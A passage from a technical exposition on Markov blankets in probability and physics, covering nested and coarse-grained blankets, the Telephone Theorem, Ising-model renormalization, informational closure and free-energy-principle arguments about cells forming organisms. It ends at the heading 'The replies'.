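A consistent choice still exists in every distribution. Since M ∪ (T \ S) is always a blanket of S, we can remove its unnecessary members until a boundary remains, and this boundary lies within T ∪ M. For a deeper hierarchy, we can start with the outermost system and repeat this step for each level inside it.

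Working outwards from the innermost system can fail, because a boundary chosen for that system may not be part of any boundary of a larger one. Suppose A and D both record one coin, and B and E both record that coin and a second one. For A alone, {D} is a boundary. For the pair {A, B}, the only boundary is {E}, since D does not record the second coin and adds no information once E is known. This matters for methods that find the boundaries of small components first and then assemble the components into larger systems.

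### Removing a part from a whole

If we remove a part K from a system T with blanket M, then K is now outside the remaining system T \ K. By the same use of weak union, M ∪ K is a blanket for T \ K in every distribution. So if K is the part that T1 shares with another system, the unshared part of T1 has the blanket M1 ∪ K.

M alone is usually not a blanket of the remainder, T \ K. If M is an exact blanket of T, its leak for the remainder is I(T \ K; K | M), the dependence between the remainder and K once we know M. M is then an exact blanket of the remainder only if the remainder and K are independent given M.

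Some of K may be unnecessary. If we remove {x5, x6, x7} from {x3, …, x7}, M ∪ K is {x2, x5, x6, x7, x8}, but {x2, x5} is enough to shield {x3, x4}. Cohen and Parmentier trim such a set in a graph by keeping a variable only if the graph does not separate it from the remainder given all the other candidates. They also prove that variables already screened off by the candidates cannot change the result, so the search can stay within M ∪ K.

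Leaving K out of the description is different from moving it outside. If we stop recording K, decomposition ensures that M still shields the remainder from the other outside variables. Physically removing K, however, changes the probabilities themselves, just as taking an organ out of an animal changes how the other organs behave. We then can't infer anything certain about the blanket from the old distribution.

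### Successive shells

Nesting also lets us follow information outwards from a system. Call the system M0 and its blanket M1. Let M2 be a blanket of M0 and M1 together, M3 a blanket of M0, M1 and M2 together, and so on. If the system is x5 on the chain, M1 to M4 are {x4, x6}, {x3, x7}, {x2, x8} and {x1, x9}. *The Lightcone Theorem* points out that in any undirected graph, the variables exactly n steps from a region screen everything closer from everything further away.

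Each shell therefore makes the centre independent of the next shell, and the shells form what probability theorists call a Markov chain. Applying the chain rule for information in two orders gives

I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = I(M0; Mn | Mn+1) − I(M0; Mn+1 | Mn).

With exact shells, the last term is zero and the right side cannot be negative, so information about the centre cannot rise as we move outwards. This is the data processing inequality. If the shells are only approximate, information can rise from one shell to the next, but by no more than the inner shell's leak.

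For cases where only one distant target matters, Cohen and Parmentier define a directional blanket, which is the smallest necessary barrier between the system and the target, taken as close to the system as possible. For x5 and the target x9, it is {x6}, because x4 lies on the other side of x5. The sets {x6}, {x7} and {x8} form a series of barriers towards x9, and information about x5 again cannot increase from one to the next.

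To see how quickly information can fall, suppose the centre is a fair coin and each shell copies the one before it, making an error one time in ten. In a second version, the centre also contains another fair coin, which every shell copies perfectly. The table gives each shell's information about the centre in bits.

| Shell | Noisy coin only | Noisy coin and perfect coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
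| 2 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 1.198 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| limit | 0 | 1 |

### What survives at a distance

In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth compared this process to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. His Telephone Theorem describes the information that survives in the limit. Wentworth argued informally that information must either pass through almost every step almost perfectly or disappear, and that only deterministic constraints can preserve it perfectly. A deterministic constraint is a quantity, such as the face of the perfect coin, that we can calculate from either of two neighbouring shells with the same result.

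*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, gives a precise statement and proof. It assumes an infinite Markov chain M0 → M1 → M2 → …, whose variables are either discrete or have probability densities. There are then functions f1, f2, … such that

- fn(Mn) contains everything that Mn can tell us about M0;
- the values fn(Mn) converge in probability, which means that a difference of any fixed size from the limit becomes ever less likely.

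The conditional distribution P(M0 | Mn), which is the best forecast of the centre that an observer of shell n can make, is always a valid choice of fn(Mn). The theorem therefore implies that these forecasts converge as n increases.

The proof starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that information about the centre never increases from one shell to the next. This information cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough out, the loss between shell n and any later shell n+k is therefore as small as we like. This loss equals I(M0; Mn | Mn+k), so the earlier shell adds almost no information about the centre once we know the later one. The later shell adds none once we know the earlier one, so the two must give almost the same forecast of the centre.

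*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version for a single step. For variables with finitely many values, two neighbouring shells carry equal information about the centre if and only if a deterministic constraint between them carries all of that information.

Joining systems also fails in this situation. If no information is lost between two shells, each screens the centre from the other, so the shells are information equivalent unless they carry no information about the centre. The intersection property rules out this equivalence, so when it holds, information about the centre must fall at every step as long as any remains. This follows from the rules of independence but is not part of the published theorem.

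Information can decrease at every step without falling to zero. In an example of Wentworth's, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error each time. Individual pieces become less accurate, but the average length of each generation stays close to the original because the errors partly cancel. If the original lengths and the cutting errors are normally distributed with equal spread, the first generation carries 0.79 bits of information about the original. This amount falls with each later generation but stays above 0.5 bits.

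The string example also limits what "deterministic" can mean. The averages of two successive generations get closer and closer, but the probability that they are exactly equal is always zero. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* says that many readers miss this. Wentworth's original post discusses it, but a later summary says only that information is perfectly conserved or completely lost. That claim is wrong if it means that only exact constraints can carry information to the limit.

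The second correction, which the *Overview* points out, is that the theorem does not imply that distant parts of a large system interact through a low-dimensional summary (one with few numbers in it). Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect this. But the theorem also applies to a chain in which every shell copies the whole of the previous one, so the summary never gets smaller. Wentworth has since accepted that deterministic constraints need not be low-dimensional. A small summary requires an additional reason, such as noise that destroys most of the detail.

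The theorem also depends on which centre and shells we choose, and it does not give the distance at which the forecasts settle. The nine-variable chain has only four shells. The data processing inequality does give a bound over finite distances. If the centre has an entropy of 1 bit, the losses over any 100 steps cannot add up to more than 1 bit, so at least one step loses 0.01 bits or less. *Natural Abstractions* and its appendix suggest looking for such plateaus at finite distances, since useful summaries are unlikely to exist only in the limit.

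Wentworth has proposed two other approaches. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* looks for information that many parts of a system carry, such as the overall rotation of a gear, which we can estimate from any small patch of metal. One definition of this is the information about the starting state that survives indefinitely as we redraw the variables one at a time, each according to the current values of the others. Wentworth presents this as equivalent to information at a distance, but *Natural Abstractions* only sketches the argument that whatever survives at a distance is redundant in this sense, and leaves open whether a full proof is possible. Copies are a problem here too. If every variable in a system has one duplicate, redrawing one variable at a time changes nothing, so all the information counts as redundant, however local it is.

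*The Lightcone Theorem* avoids infinite limits. It considers a similar procedure that starts from a typical state of an undirected model and redraws variables according to their neighbours' values. After t rounds, any regions at least 2t steps apart are independent given the starting state, because influence travels at most one step per round, so only the starting state can have affected more than one of them.

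This result is exact at finite distances, but the starting state is a complete copy of the system rather than a set of variables between the two regions. It also already contains any long-range agreement, such as the common value of two distant variables that always match. Wentworth acknowledges that most of the starting state is irrelevant at a distance and leaves open how to find a smaller approximate summary.

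## Moving to a coarser description

Scientists rarely describe a system in full detail. They replace the motion of molecules with a temperature, or the firing of single neurons with an average rate. This coarse-graining can destroy a Markov blanket, create one or leave it intact, depending on which variables lose detail.

### Which variables lose detail

In the earlier example of copied coin flips, if a system T, its blanket M and the outside R all record the same two independent flips, reducing M to the first flip causes a leak of 1 bit.

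Dropping detail from the system can have the opposite effect. Let T again record both flips, and let two outside variables X and Y show the first and second flip respectively. Then the only blanket of T is the trivial one, {X, Y}. If we describe T by its first flip alone, {X} becomes a blanket.

A general rule covers both cases. Let S be a summary of M. The chain rule gives

I(T; R | S) ≤ I(T; R | M) + [I(T; M) − I(T; S)].

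The bracketed term is the information about T that the summary loses, so the new leak is at most the old leak plus this loss. Summarising T or R, by contrast, cannot increase the leak, by the data processing inequality. In the first example, the leak disappears again if we also remove the second flip from T.

Physicists have proved similar results for rows of variables with short-range interactions. According to *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), a block's summary still screens its two sides from each other if it keeps all the information the block has about its surroundings. Bertoni and Renes extend this to imperfect summaries in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* (2021), showing that the leak between the two sides is at most the information the summary loses about the block's boundary.

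A summary can also lose information without leaking. For example, if each variable in the undirected chain of nine is a fair coin that matches its neighbour nine times in ten, x4, x5 and x6 can be summarised by a single value. Keeping only x5 loses 0.21 bits about x3, but x5 still screens x3 from x7 exactly. Keeping the majority value loses slightly less, 0.19 bits, and leaks 0.001 bits, so it preserves more information about its neighbours but is a slightly worse blanket.

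### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the present state is a blanket between the past and the future. Suppose we sort the states into groups and record only which group the chain is in. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition under which the grouped chain is still Markov, whatever the starting probabilities. For any two groups G and H, every state in G must have the same total probability of moving into H at the next step. We then call the chain strongly lumpable.

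*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the theorem and illustrates it with Kemeny and Snell's three-state example of the weather in the Land of Oz.

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

We can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. If we know that today is bad, older records don't help us predict whether tomorrow will be bad or nice.

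Merging rain and nice weather into "no snow" does not give a Markov chain, because snow follows rain with probability 1/4 and a nice day with probability 1/2. After a day without snow, the long-run chance of snow tomorrow is 3/8 if it snowed yesterday and 5/16 if it did not. Yesterday's weather matters because it helps us guess whether today is rainy or nice. Once we know whether it snowed today, knowing whether it snowed yesterday adds an average of 0.0017 bits of information about whether it will snow tomorrow, while knowing today's exact weather adds 0.026 bits.

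*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property. But a coarser description can be Markov even when a finer one is not, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out. Suppose we add to the weather example an unrelated coin that someone turns over one day in ten. Recording the coin and whether it snows does not give a Markov chain, but recording only the coin does.

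A grouped chain can also be Markov for only some starting probabilities, which is known as weak lumpability. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four states. From states 1 and 3 the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Merging 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B, turns the chain into a sequence of letters. If all four states are equally likely at the start, this sequence behaves like fair coin tosses, so past letters don't help predict future ones. But the exact state determines the next letter, so given the current letter, there is still a leak of 1 bit between the exact state and the future letters.

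The same mathematics applies to variables in a row. Let x1 to x9 each take one of the three weather values, and let the table give the probabilities for each variable based on the one before it. If we record only "bad" or "nice" at every position, x5 still has the blanket {x4, x6}. If we record only "snow" or "no snow", a variable's nearest neighbours do not always form a blanket for it.

### Thinning out an Ising lattice

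The Ising model is the standard example of coarse-graining in physics. Each site of a lattice has a spin s, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down), and the probability of a pattern of spins is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ), where the sum covers all neighbouring pairs. When the coupling K is positive, neighbours tend to have the same spin, and K grows as the temperature falls. The blanket of a spin is its set of neighbours, two on a chain and four on a square lattice.

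One way to coarsen the model is decimation, which means keeping some of the spins and summing over all values of the others. On a chain, we can remove every second spin. Summing over s₂, which lies between s₁ and s₃, gives

2 cosh K(s₁ + s₃) = C exp(K′s₁s₃), with K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Here C is a constant, and an equivalent formula is tanh K′ = tanh² K. The removed spin had only two neighbours, so the sum links only those two. The remaining spins form another nearest-neighbour chain with a different coupling, as *Exact three spin correlation function relations* (2020) also describes. If we remove the even-numbered spins from the nine-variable chain, the blanket of x5 changes from {x4, x6} to {x3, x7}. If neighbours originally agreed 90 per cent of the time, tanh K was 0.8. After one step, tanh K′ is 0.64, so the new neighbours agree 82 per cent of the time.

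On a square lattice, we can remove the spins on the black squares of a chessboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours, so the sum links all four:

2 cosh K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) = C exp(K₂ Σ sᵢsⱼ + K₃s₁s₂s₃s₄),

where the sum on the right covers the six pairs. We can find K₂ and K₃ by inserting the possible totals of the four spins, which are 0, ±2 and ±4. Two remaining spins that are diagonal neighbours on the old lattice share two removed spins, so their coupling K₁ is 2K₂. The last column of the table gives the values at the critical point, K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407, above which the spins of an infinite lattice line up mostly in one direction.

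| Spins that interact | Coupling | Value at the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal neighbours on the old lattice | K₁ = ¼ ln cosh 4K | 0.2747 |
| Spins two steps apart in a row or column | K₂ = ⅛ ln cosh 4K | 0.1373 |
| The four spins around a removed one | K₃ = K₂ − ½ ln cosh 2K | −0.0360 |

Each remaining spin now has four partners of the first kind and four of the second, so its blanket grows from four sites to eight. *Absence of Phase Transition for Antiferromagnetic Potts Models* finds the same eight partners in a related model whose spins can take more than two values.

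If we remove every second spin again, some of the spins we sum over interact with one another, so the sum no longer splits into small separate pieces. The removed spins form a connected network that touches every remaining spin, so the graph allows a direct coupling between any two remaining spins. It no longer guarantees that a spin has a blanket smaller than the set of all other remaining spins. Many of these couplings may be very weak.

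The choice of summary affects how strong the new couplings are. Bertoni and Renes showed that summarising a single block creates new couplings only among the spins on its boundary. They also compared all 65,536 fixed rules for turning a 2 × 2 block of the square lattice into one spin. At high temperatures, keeping one of the four spins preserved the most information about the boundary. Close to the critical point, a majority vote with a fixed rule for ties did best, and breaking ties at random did much worse.

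### Coarse spins without locality

A spin with infinitely many partners may still have an approximate blanket if distant partners hardly matter. On an infinite lattice, the relevant property is quasilocality. Suppose we fix all the other spins within some distance of a chosen spin. The distribution is quasilocal if the influence of the spins further out on the chosen spin fades to zero as this distance grows, whatever values we gave the fixed spins. In a quasilocal distribution, a thick enough layer of surrounding spins therefore always works as an approximate blanket.

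van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, prove that coarse spins can lose this property after a single step. Their first example, which builds on work by Robert Griffiths, Paul Pearce and Robert Israel, keeps only those spins of the square lattice whose two coordinates are both even. The argument runs as follows.

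1. Fix the kept spins in an alternating pattern of up and down. Each removed spin then either lies between an up spin and a down spin, whose effects cancel, or has no kept neighbour at all.
2. The removed spins therefore behave like a lattice with no outside influence. Summing over those that have just two removed neighbours leaves an ordinary square Ising lattice with the coupling K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, the same formula as for the chain.
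3. If K′ is above the critical value of 0.4407, this hidden lattice has two possible phases, one mostly up and one mostly down. This requires K to be above 0.764, which means a temperature below about 58 per cent of the critical temperature.
4. Surround the alternating region with a ring of kept spins that all point up. The ring pushes the hidden lattice into its upward phase, which raises the average value of the kept spin at the centre. A ring of down spins lowers it. The difference between the two cases stays above a fixed amount, however large the alternating region is.

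Although we know every kept spin between the ring and the centre, these spins don't screen the centre, because the influence travels through the hidden spins. No interaction with finite total strength at each site can produce such a distribution.

At low temperatures and without a magnetic field, van Enter and colleagues prove this failure for

- decimation that keeps every second, third or more widely spaced spin along each axis, in two or more dimensions;
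- the Kadanoff transformation, which draws each block's spin at random with odds that favour the block's total, for any block size in two or more dimensions;
- majority votes in two dimensions with blocks of 7 × 7, 41 × 41, 239 × 239 and certain larger sizes;
- block averages with an even block size, in two or more dimensions.

In three or more dimensions, the result for decimation and the Kadanoff transformation also holds in a weak magnetic field. For block averages, it holds in a field of any strength. Van Enter and colleagues could not prove the result for majority votes on 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 blocks, but they suspect that the obstacles are technical.

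Coarse-graining is usually more reliable at higher temperatures. Earlier proofs established well-behaved coarse interactions at high temperature, although *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* cites later work on block-spin transformations that are ill-defined at arbitrarily high temperatures. Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, reports that the proven failures are mostly at low temperatures and that only a few extend to or above the critical temperature. It is still unknown whether the usual transformations are well defined at the critical point.

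Arz also notes that this failure cannot occur on a finite lattice, where every strictly positive distribution comes from some interaction. He proposes building the theory from a sequence of growing finite lattices. This avoids the failure, but blankets can still be large because an interaction on a finite lattice can link every spin to every other.

Quasilocality is a worst-case requirement, whereas the leak in bits is an average. As we include more of the surrounding spins, the information they give about the centre rises towards what all the other spins give. By the chain rule, the average leak past a large enough layer therefore tends to zero in every distribution, including those that van Enter and colleagues studied. Long alternating patterns are too rare to affect the average much. A boundary defined by its average leak can survive this kind of coarse-graining, but one that must hold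 in every configuration may not.

### Fast details and slow summaries

A common reason to expect a coarse description to work is a separation of timescales, in which the details change much faster than the summary. The details soon stop depending on how the system reached its present coarse state, so the coarse past adds little to predictions made from that state.

Suppose a group contains two states, a and b. A process in a has a 2 per cent chance of leaving the group at each step, and a process in b has no chance of leaving at that step. If the process stays, its state is redrawn with probability r, with a and b equally likely. A newly arrived process is equally likely to be in either state, so its chance of leaving is 1 per cent. A process that has long been in the group is more likely to be in b, and its chance of leaving depends on r, which sets how fast the two states mix.

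| Probability r of a fresh random choice | Chance of leaving after a long stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 0.1 | 0.91% |
| 0.01 | 0.38% |
| 0 | 0% |

With fast mixing, the current group is a good blanket between the coarse past and the coarse future. It does not screen off the details, because knowing whether the process is in a or b still helps predict the next step, even when r is 1, though this advantage disappears at the next random choice.

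The omitted details must also change much faster than the summary as a whole, not just individually. In the Ising example, individual hidden spins may flip quickly, but a large lattice below its critical temperature stays in one phase for a very long time. The phase is then a slow variable that the summary omits. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) separates slow from fast blanket states when it moves from one scale to the next.

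### Closed levels

Rosas and colleagues study a stricter condition. Let X be a detailed process and Z a coarse version of it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

The coarse past is then an exact Markov blanket between the coarse future and all the past details.

To define causal closure, Rosas and colleagues sort detailed histories into classes that give the same forecast for the coarse future, and sort coarse histories in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one, so that every detail that matters for the coarse future is visible in the coarse past. They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

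For a stationary Markov chain that can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle, strong lumpability implies closure. Closure implies strong lumpability if the grouped process is itself Markov. In a chain with three states a, b and c, merging a and b gives a closed level exactly when both have the same probability of moving to c. The four-state chain that looks like coin tosses is Markov after grouping, but its grouped level is not closed.

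A closed level may need a longer memory than the original chain. Suppose a process cycles through a, b, c and d in that order, and we merge a with b and c with d. We cannot tell from the current group alone whether the process is about to leave it, but we can tell from the last two groups. The level is therefore closed, but its blanket covers two time steps instead of one.

Gas in two connected chambers is a simple physical example. In the model, a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber at each step. The number of molecules in the first chamber is closed because its next change depends only on that number, not on which molecules are there.

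Rosas and colleagues also show that the total energy of an Ising model is closed, assuming that rearranging the spins never changes the energy. A lattice with only nearest-neighbour interactions does not meet this assumption. On a ring of six spins, a pattern with one down spin has the same energy as a pattern with three adjacent down spins. A single flip can make all six spins agree in the first pattern but not in the second, so the two patterns give different probabilities for the next energy value.

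Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, gives a more general reason for closure. Suppose certain rearrangements of a Markov process's states leave all its transition probabilities unchanged. Merging all states that these rearrangements turn into one another gives a closed level. A subset of the rearrangements that forms a mathematical group gives a finer closed level, so one system can have a hierarchy of closed levels.

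Rosas tested the idea on networks of 400 artificial neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random summaries of the same size. But merging states by symmetry can also remove the parts whose blankets we want to find. For example, if we merge all patterns on a lattice that differ only by a shift, the coarse description no longer contains locations.

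Exact closure is rare, so approximate versions matter in practice. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures how badly the coarse level reproduces the summarised dynamics and how poorly a coarse state represents the detailed states it covers. Both defects must be small for a summary to be usable. Estimation can still be difficult, and Rosas and colleagues name the number of possible history classes as the main obstacle to applying their theory to data from large systems.

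*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* stresses that closure in observed data does not guarantee closure under intervention. Suppose two variables u and v start out equal, v never changes, and u copies v at each step. Recording u alone gives a closed level. But if someone changes u and leaves v alone, u returns to its old value at the next step, which the coarse description cannot predict. Rosas and colleagues likewise limit their causal reading to systems whose detailed description is complete.

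Closure shields a coarse description from its own finer details, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts of that description have blankets against one another. Suppose every variable in the two-coin-flip example from the beginning of this section keeps its value forever. Any summary of the whole is then closed, because a quantity that never changes predicts itself perfectly. But if we reduce the blanket to its first flip and leave the system and the outside in full detail, they still share 1 bit at every moment that the reduced blanket doesn't account for.

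## Cells that form an organism: the claim that blankets assemble

So far, an analyst has chosen which systems to join, but the cells of an embryo join by themselves. Several researchers who work with the free energy principle claim that the cells' Markov blankets then assemble into a larger blanket around the organism.

### The free energy principle

In Friston's principle, the blanket's sensory states s and active states a lie between the internal states i of the system and the external states e of its surroundings. In a cell, s and a could be the receptors on the membrane and the protein filaments beneath it, i the chemistry inside and e the fluid outside. All four change over time under fixed laws plus random noise, but not every state influences every other:

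- e and s respond to e, s and a, but not to i;
- a and i respond to s, a and i, but not to e.

We call this the sparse-coupling rule. The theory also assumes that the whole settles into a steady state, meaning a probability distribution that no longer changes, and that {s, a} is a Markov blanket between i and e in this distribution. We can then read the internal states as encoding a forecast q of the external ones. Variational free energy scores the forecast:

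F = −log p(s, a) + D(q, p(e | s, a)).

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the blanket is in an unusual state. The second measures how far q is from the correct probabilities. It cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. According to the principle, a system with a blanket behaves as if it were reducing F. Changes in its internal states improve the forecast, which corresponds to perception, and changes in its active states make the blanket's state less surprising, which corresponds to action. Friston calls the combination active inference.

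### The argument for blankets of blankets

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) applies the principle so widely that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam count as a simple case of active inference, with the beam as the blanket between them. Unlike clocks, organisms can also select actions by their expected consequences.

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that an organism consists of "Markov blankets of Markov blankets". Cells form tissues, tissues form organs and organs form animals. We can tell the members of each level apart, so each must have a blanket, and the same division into four kinds of state recurs at every level. The slow behaviour of the whole constrains the fast behaviour of its parts and so maintains the larger blanket. This blanket need not follow the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped in its hairs,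 and Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket.

The weak step is inferring that things have blankets from the fact that we can tell them apart. The claim has content only if the blanket is smaller than the trivial one, and we can easily distinguish two organs even when they leak information to each other. The argument also gives no rule for deriving the organism's blanket from its cells' blankets. Neighbouring cells that respond alike resemble the noisy coins discussed earlier, whose individual blankets were nearly perfect but combined into a very poor joint one.

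Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that nested blankets emerge by self-organisation. For that they refer to a separate simulation.

### Sixteen cells with three possible roles

Palacios, Razi and colleagues report that simulation in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020). It starts with sixteen identical cells that can move in a plane. Each cell can release three chemical signals. It senses its own output and the combined output of the other cells, with each contribution shrinking as e^(−d) at distance d.

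A cell's internal state gives the probabilities that it is an internal, active or sensory cell. Its "prior beliefs" are predictions that Palacios and colleagues wrote into the equations of every cell. According to these predictions, a cell releases only its own type's signal and receives the following signals from other cells.

| Type of cell | Predicted signals from others |
|---|---|
| Internal | internal, active |
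| Active | internal, active, sensory |
| Sensory | active, sensory |

Under the equations, each cell shrinks the gap between predicted and sensed signals by revising its type, changing what it releases and moving. The cells ended up with one internal cell in the centre, active cells around it and sensory cells on the edge. Changing how fast signals fade or how easily cells move altered the pattern, and some settings produced more than one internal cell.

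A second simulation has sixteen groups of sixteen cells. Every cell now has two types, one for its role within its group and one for its group's role among the groups. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one group and assumed that the other fifteen groups behaved like its average. The cells quickly settled into types within their group but took much longer to agree on the group's role, and some remained uncertain until the final time step. The groups then also divided into internal, active and sensory types.

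### How much the priors put in

At both levels, Palacios and colleagues count a member as part of the blanket if its own internal states classify it as active or sensory. They report no test of conditional independence. Such a test would be uninformative in the first simulation because there are no external states. The active and sensory cells are all the cells other than the internal one, so they are trivially its blanket.

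The layers follow closely from the table of predictions. Internal and sensory cells that come near each other receive signals that their equations do not predict, so they move apart. Active cells fit between them because both types predict the active cells' signals. The priors do not specify the number or positions of each type of cell, so these emerged, but the rule that internal and sensory cells do not communicate was specified from the start.

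Swapping the labels "internal" and "sensory" throughout the published equations also leaves the predictions unchanged, so every run with an internal cell in the centre has a corresponding run with a sensory cell there. The priors alone therefore cannot explain why the internal type ends up inside. Something else, such as the starting state, must determine which type does.

The layers also do not cut off communication completely. A signal fades with distance d as e^(−d), so it never reaches zero, and the noise in the simulated senses has a standard deviation of only e^(−8). A full-strength signal therefore stands out from the noise up to a distance of about eight units.

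The second simulation started with the division into sixteen groups already set. Under the published coupling equations, every cell in the simulated group, whatever its local type, senses the average signal of the other groups and contributes equally to its own group's signal. The group's internal cells therefore communicate directly with the outside, bypassing the active and sensory cells that are supposed to shield them.

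The results and discussion sections also differ on how robust the result is. In the results, Palacios and colleagues report the same arrangement from different random starting points. In the discussion, they describe the behaviour as sensitive to initial conditions and warn that cells placed too far from their final positions may never form a bounded structure. They call the priors "carefully crafted" and do not claim that every collection of systems that minimise free energy will organise itself this way. Their simulation shows that cells can sort themselves into layers without a blueprint of the final shape, but it does not establish whether those layers screen anything off.

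### Explicit conditions for a collective

de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, states conditions under which several agents, such as robots, form a larger one. He assumes that each agent already has a blanket, then adds three requirements for the group:

- E1, blanket-mediated coupling: agents influence one another only through their blanket states and the environment between them, never directly from interior to interior.
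- E2, timescale separation: processes within each agent are faster than the coupling between agents, so slow averages can replace the fast details.
- E3, collective steady state: the group as a whole has a probability distribution that no longer changes.

E3 can hold only approximately for an embryo, which keeps growing, or for a team whose match ends after ninety minutes.

To find the collective blanket, de Vries divides each agent's sensory and active states into those that face other agents in the group and those that face the world outside it. The outward-facing states form the collective blanket. The inward-facing states become part of the collective interior, along with the agents' internal states and the medium that connects them.

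In the nine-variable chain, suppose one agent has the interior x3 and the blanket {x2, x4}, and another has the interior x7 and the blanket {x6, x8}. The medium between them is x5, and the outside world is x1 and x9. The collective blanket is {x2, x8}, and the collective interior is {x3, x4, x5, x6, x7}, which includes x5 even though it belongs to neither agent. If we left x5 out of the interior, it would have to join the blanket, because it touches both x4 and x6.

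### When the medium touches the outside

In the chain, x5 has contact only with the two agents. Air is rarely that isolated, and E1, as de Vries states it, does not require the medium to be isolated.

Suppose one person says "yes" or "no" to another with equal probability, and one time in ten a passing lorry's noise reverses the word in the air. The speaker's thoughts affect the rest of the world only through the spoken word, and the listener's thoughts depend on the rest of the world only through the word that arrives. Both people have exact blankets, and all influence between them passes through those blankets and the air, as E1 requires. But if we include the air in the collective interior, that interior contains both the spoken word and the word that arrives, and comparing them reveals whether the lorry passed. Unless the pair's outward-facing states also carry this information, the collective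 blanket leaks 0.47 bits, the full entropy of an event with probability 0.1.

Examining either person alone would not reveal the leak. The spoken word alone carries no information about the lorry, and neither does the word that arrives, since it is "yes" half the time in either case. The information is purely synergistic, meaning that it is available only from the two words together.

Moving the air from the interior into the blanket does not help. Both the spoken word and the lorry affect the word that arrives, so once we know which word arrived, the spoken word still reveals whether the lorry passed, and the leak remains 0.47 bits. The blanket also needs to include whatever lets the disturbance in. If the noise enters through a window, the vibration of the pane can serve as a blanket state, but the pane belongs to neither person. Outdoors, the boundary would have to include a shell of air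 around the pair, which we cannot describe if we treat the air as a single variable.

E1 therefore also needs the absorbed medium to have no direct contact with the outside. Cells in an animal come closer to meeting this requirement than people in the open do, because the skin, which is itself made of cells, separates the fluid between the cells from the surroundings. De Vries's own example, a robot football team, meets it less well. He counts the passing lanes between teammates as part of the shared medium and the opponents as external, but an opponent can step into a passing lane. He presents the example as schematic, not as a formal derivation.

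### Sparse coupling without a blanket

The sparse coupling in E1 does not ensure that the outward-facing states screen off the collective interior, even with an isolated medium, although de Vries says it does. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, had already made the corresponding objection to the principle at its lowest level, arguing that obeying the sparse-coupling rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a blanket.

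A simplified version of the pendulum clocks shows why. Let b be the position of the beam, and let i and e be the positions of the two pendulums. All three tend to return to zero, all three receive independent noise of equal strength, and the beam pushes both pendulums with strength c:

db/dt = −b + noise

di/dt = −i + cb + noise

de/dt = −e + cb + noise.

Neither pendulum influences the other, but in the steady state they are still correlated once we know the beam's position, b. That correlation is c²/(4 + c²). The mutual information between the pendulums given b is 0.03 bits when c is 1, 0.21 bits when c is 2 and 0.98 bits when c is 5. The pendulums respond to the beam with a delay, so both carry information about its recent position that cannot be recovered from its present position.

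Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied a whole class of such linear models, assuming weak coupling and equal noise. When each kind of state is a single variable, the main term that prevents {s, a} from being a blanket is proportional to

C(s→e) C(s→i) + C(a→e) C(a→i),

where C is the strength of each influence. The blanket fails when one of its own states pushes both sides, as the beam does, unless the two products happen to cancel. The size of this term is second order, meaning that it shrinks with the square of the coupling strength. Aguilera and colleagues compared three designs.

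| Design | Is {s, a} a blanket? |
|---|---|
| All influences that the sparse-coupling rule allows | Generally not, from second order on |
| One-way circle through the four kinds of state | Yes to second order, but generally not for stronger coupling |
| Chain e – s – a – i, equal influence in both directions between neighbours | Yes to second order, and exactly if all couplings are symmetrical |

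The circle does give an exact blanket in some cases. If each kind of state is a single variable and all four links are equally strong, a direct calculation shows that the blanket is exact at any link strength for which the circle is stable.

Aguilera and colleagues doubt that organisms have the required symmetry, since living things act on their surroundings differently from how their surroundings act on them. They also question whether a system with the right blanket must behave as if it were making inferences. The theory concerns the average rate of change over many histories that share the same blanket state, which can differ greatly from the rate of change of the average. In a simulation with symmetrical links, a variable that strictly followed the free energy gradient drifted randomly, while the most likely external state did not. A group with a collective blanket might therefore not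 be a collective agent.

### The replies

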